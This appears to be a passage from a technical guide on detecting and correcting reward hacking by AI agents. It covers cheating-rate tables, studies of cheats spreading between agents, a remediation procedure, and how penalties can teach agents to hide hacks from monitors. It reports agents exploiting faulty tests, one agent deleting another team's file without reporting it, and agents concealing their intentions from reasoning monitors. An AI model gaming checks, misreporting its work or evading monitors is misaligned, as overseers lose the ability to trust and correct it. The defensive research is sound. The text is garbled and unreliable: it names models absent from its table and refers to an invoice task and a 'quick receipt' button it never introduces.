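| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A check that measured only free space would pass this attempt because it lacks a frame condition, a requirement about what must stay unchanged. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes cases like this as well as opening a forbidden file, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those from the planted folders.

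Small differences in the ranking mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. That range includes the scores of Gemini 4 Neon's nearest rivals but not that of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The tracker describes released models. If one of them is trained further, a low rate means that the agent will probably find fewer shortcuts at first, but the rate could rise if a faulty check rewards the shortcuts it does find.

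### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up a shortcut from each other without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained one faulty test, which agents could pass only by doing something the instructions forbade. In the main team experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

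Rejecting cheats reduced their spread but didn't stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left it in the shared record, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents cut the cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

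Hu and colleagues also found that, after seeing ten submissions from a model that had learned to cheat in training, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks 84.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. Reviewing the code before accepting it reduced hacks, but separate reviewing agents also rejected some honest solutions.

In a set-up like CUA-Gym, each attempt has its own machine and the agents can't see each other's work. But some systems let agents share notes or reuse earlier solutions. Their developers should delete a detected hack from the shared record, because other agents can still learn the hack from an entry marked as rejected.

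### What to do after finding a hack

When the audit finds a shortcut, the developer can respond in this order:

1. **Stop the run.** Save the model's checkpoints, the recorded attempts and their final states before anything overwrites them.
2. **Find the cause.** Have people examine several of the attempts. The "quick receipt" button is an ordinary part of the application, so the check needs another condition. If the agent had reached the database, the developer would have to close that route.
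3. **Repair the check.** Add the shortcut to the list of planted faults and repeat the acceptance procedure.
4. **Rescore the stored attempts.** This shows when the shortcut first appeared. Other tasks that use the same checking code need rescoring too.
5. **Choose a checkpoint** from which to resume.

Rescoring works only if the developer has saved the evidence that the repaired check reads. For the invoice task, this evidence is a copy of the small database and the delivered emails. Saving a whole virtual machine for each of two million attempts would be impractical, but saving a sample from every update should be enough to show when the problem began.

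Correcting the stored rewards doesn't undo the updates that the wrong rewards caused. In the invented run, the developer could continue from update 500 with the repaired check. If the 21% success rate applied equally to every task, about 98% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one real success, so training could reinforce doing the whole job and discourage the shortcut. Alternatively, the developer could return to the model from update 200, which did the whole job 42% of the time, almost as often as the best model in the table, and hardly ever used the button.

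Going back to an earlier checkpoint discards 300 updates of training, but it also removes any other habits the agent learned along with the shortcut. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* introduces a dataset of 8,993 tasks and reports that models trained to imitate minor hacks hacked more on other tasks. This result and the evidence that misalignment can spread from learned cheating make going back the safer choice after tampering. The case is weaker for an ordinary shortcut like "quick receipt". None of these studies compared going back with continuing on a repaired check, so the developer should test both checkpoints on planted shortcuts before deciding. If the examples used for imitation contained the hack, the agent may already have learned it by the first checkpoint of the reinforcement learning run.

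### Penalties and the risk of concealment

A developer with a good detector may want to penalise the hacks it finds. Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *LifeVal*, OpenAI's benchmark of consumer tasks. One grader scores the work, partly by comparing the environment before and after the attempt. A separate hack grader checks whether the agent used the environment's internal interfaces, and any attempt it catches scores zero. This rule is sensible for an evaluation, because the score doesn't change the agent.

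In training, the attempts that the detector misses matter more. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail the task, but two use a hack that the reward check accepts. The detector catches one hack, which gets −1, while the other gets 1 and the six honest failures get 0. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives the undetected hack an advantage of +2, the detected one −2, and the honest failures 0. From this group, the model learns only to favor hacks that escape detection over hacks that get caught. Scoring the detected hack as zero instead would still give the undetected one an advantage of +2.65. With a repaired check, all eight attempts would score zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

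There is evidence that agents learn this difference. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor part of the reward, agents under strong optimisation kept hacking but stopped revealing their intentions there. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, in which penalising only a model's final actions could also produce concealment, and the concealment carried over to new tasks.

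The Qwen team's result is the main counterargument. The team's penalties coincided with a large rise in clean passes and relied on logged actions, which are harder to disguise than reasoning. Some behaviour, such as looking up a published solution, also leaves no trace in the final state, so fixing a state check can't remove the reward for it.

A reasonable policy is to fix the check or block the exploit whenever possible, and to penalize only the hacks that remain. The penalties should depend on logs that the agent can't alter, and the developer should leave the agent's reasoning out of the reward so that the reasoning remains useful as a warning of hacking. At least one other monitor should have no effect on training. If the detector used for penalties finds fewer and fewer hacks while this monitor finds as many as before, the agent is probably learning to avoid detection. The developer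 should then remove the penalties and return to a checkpoint from before they took effect.
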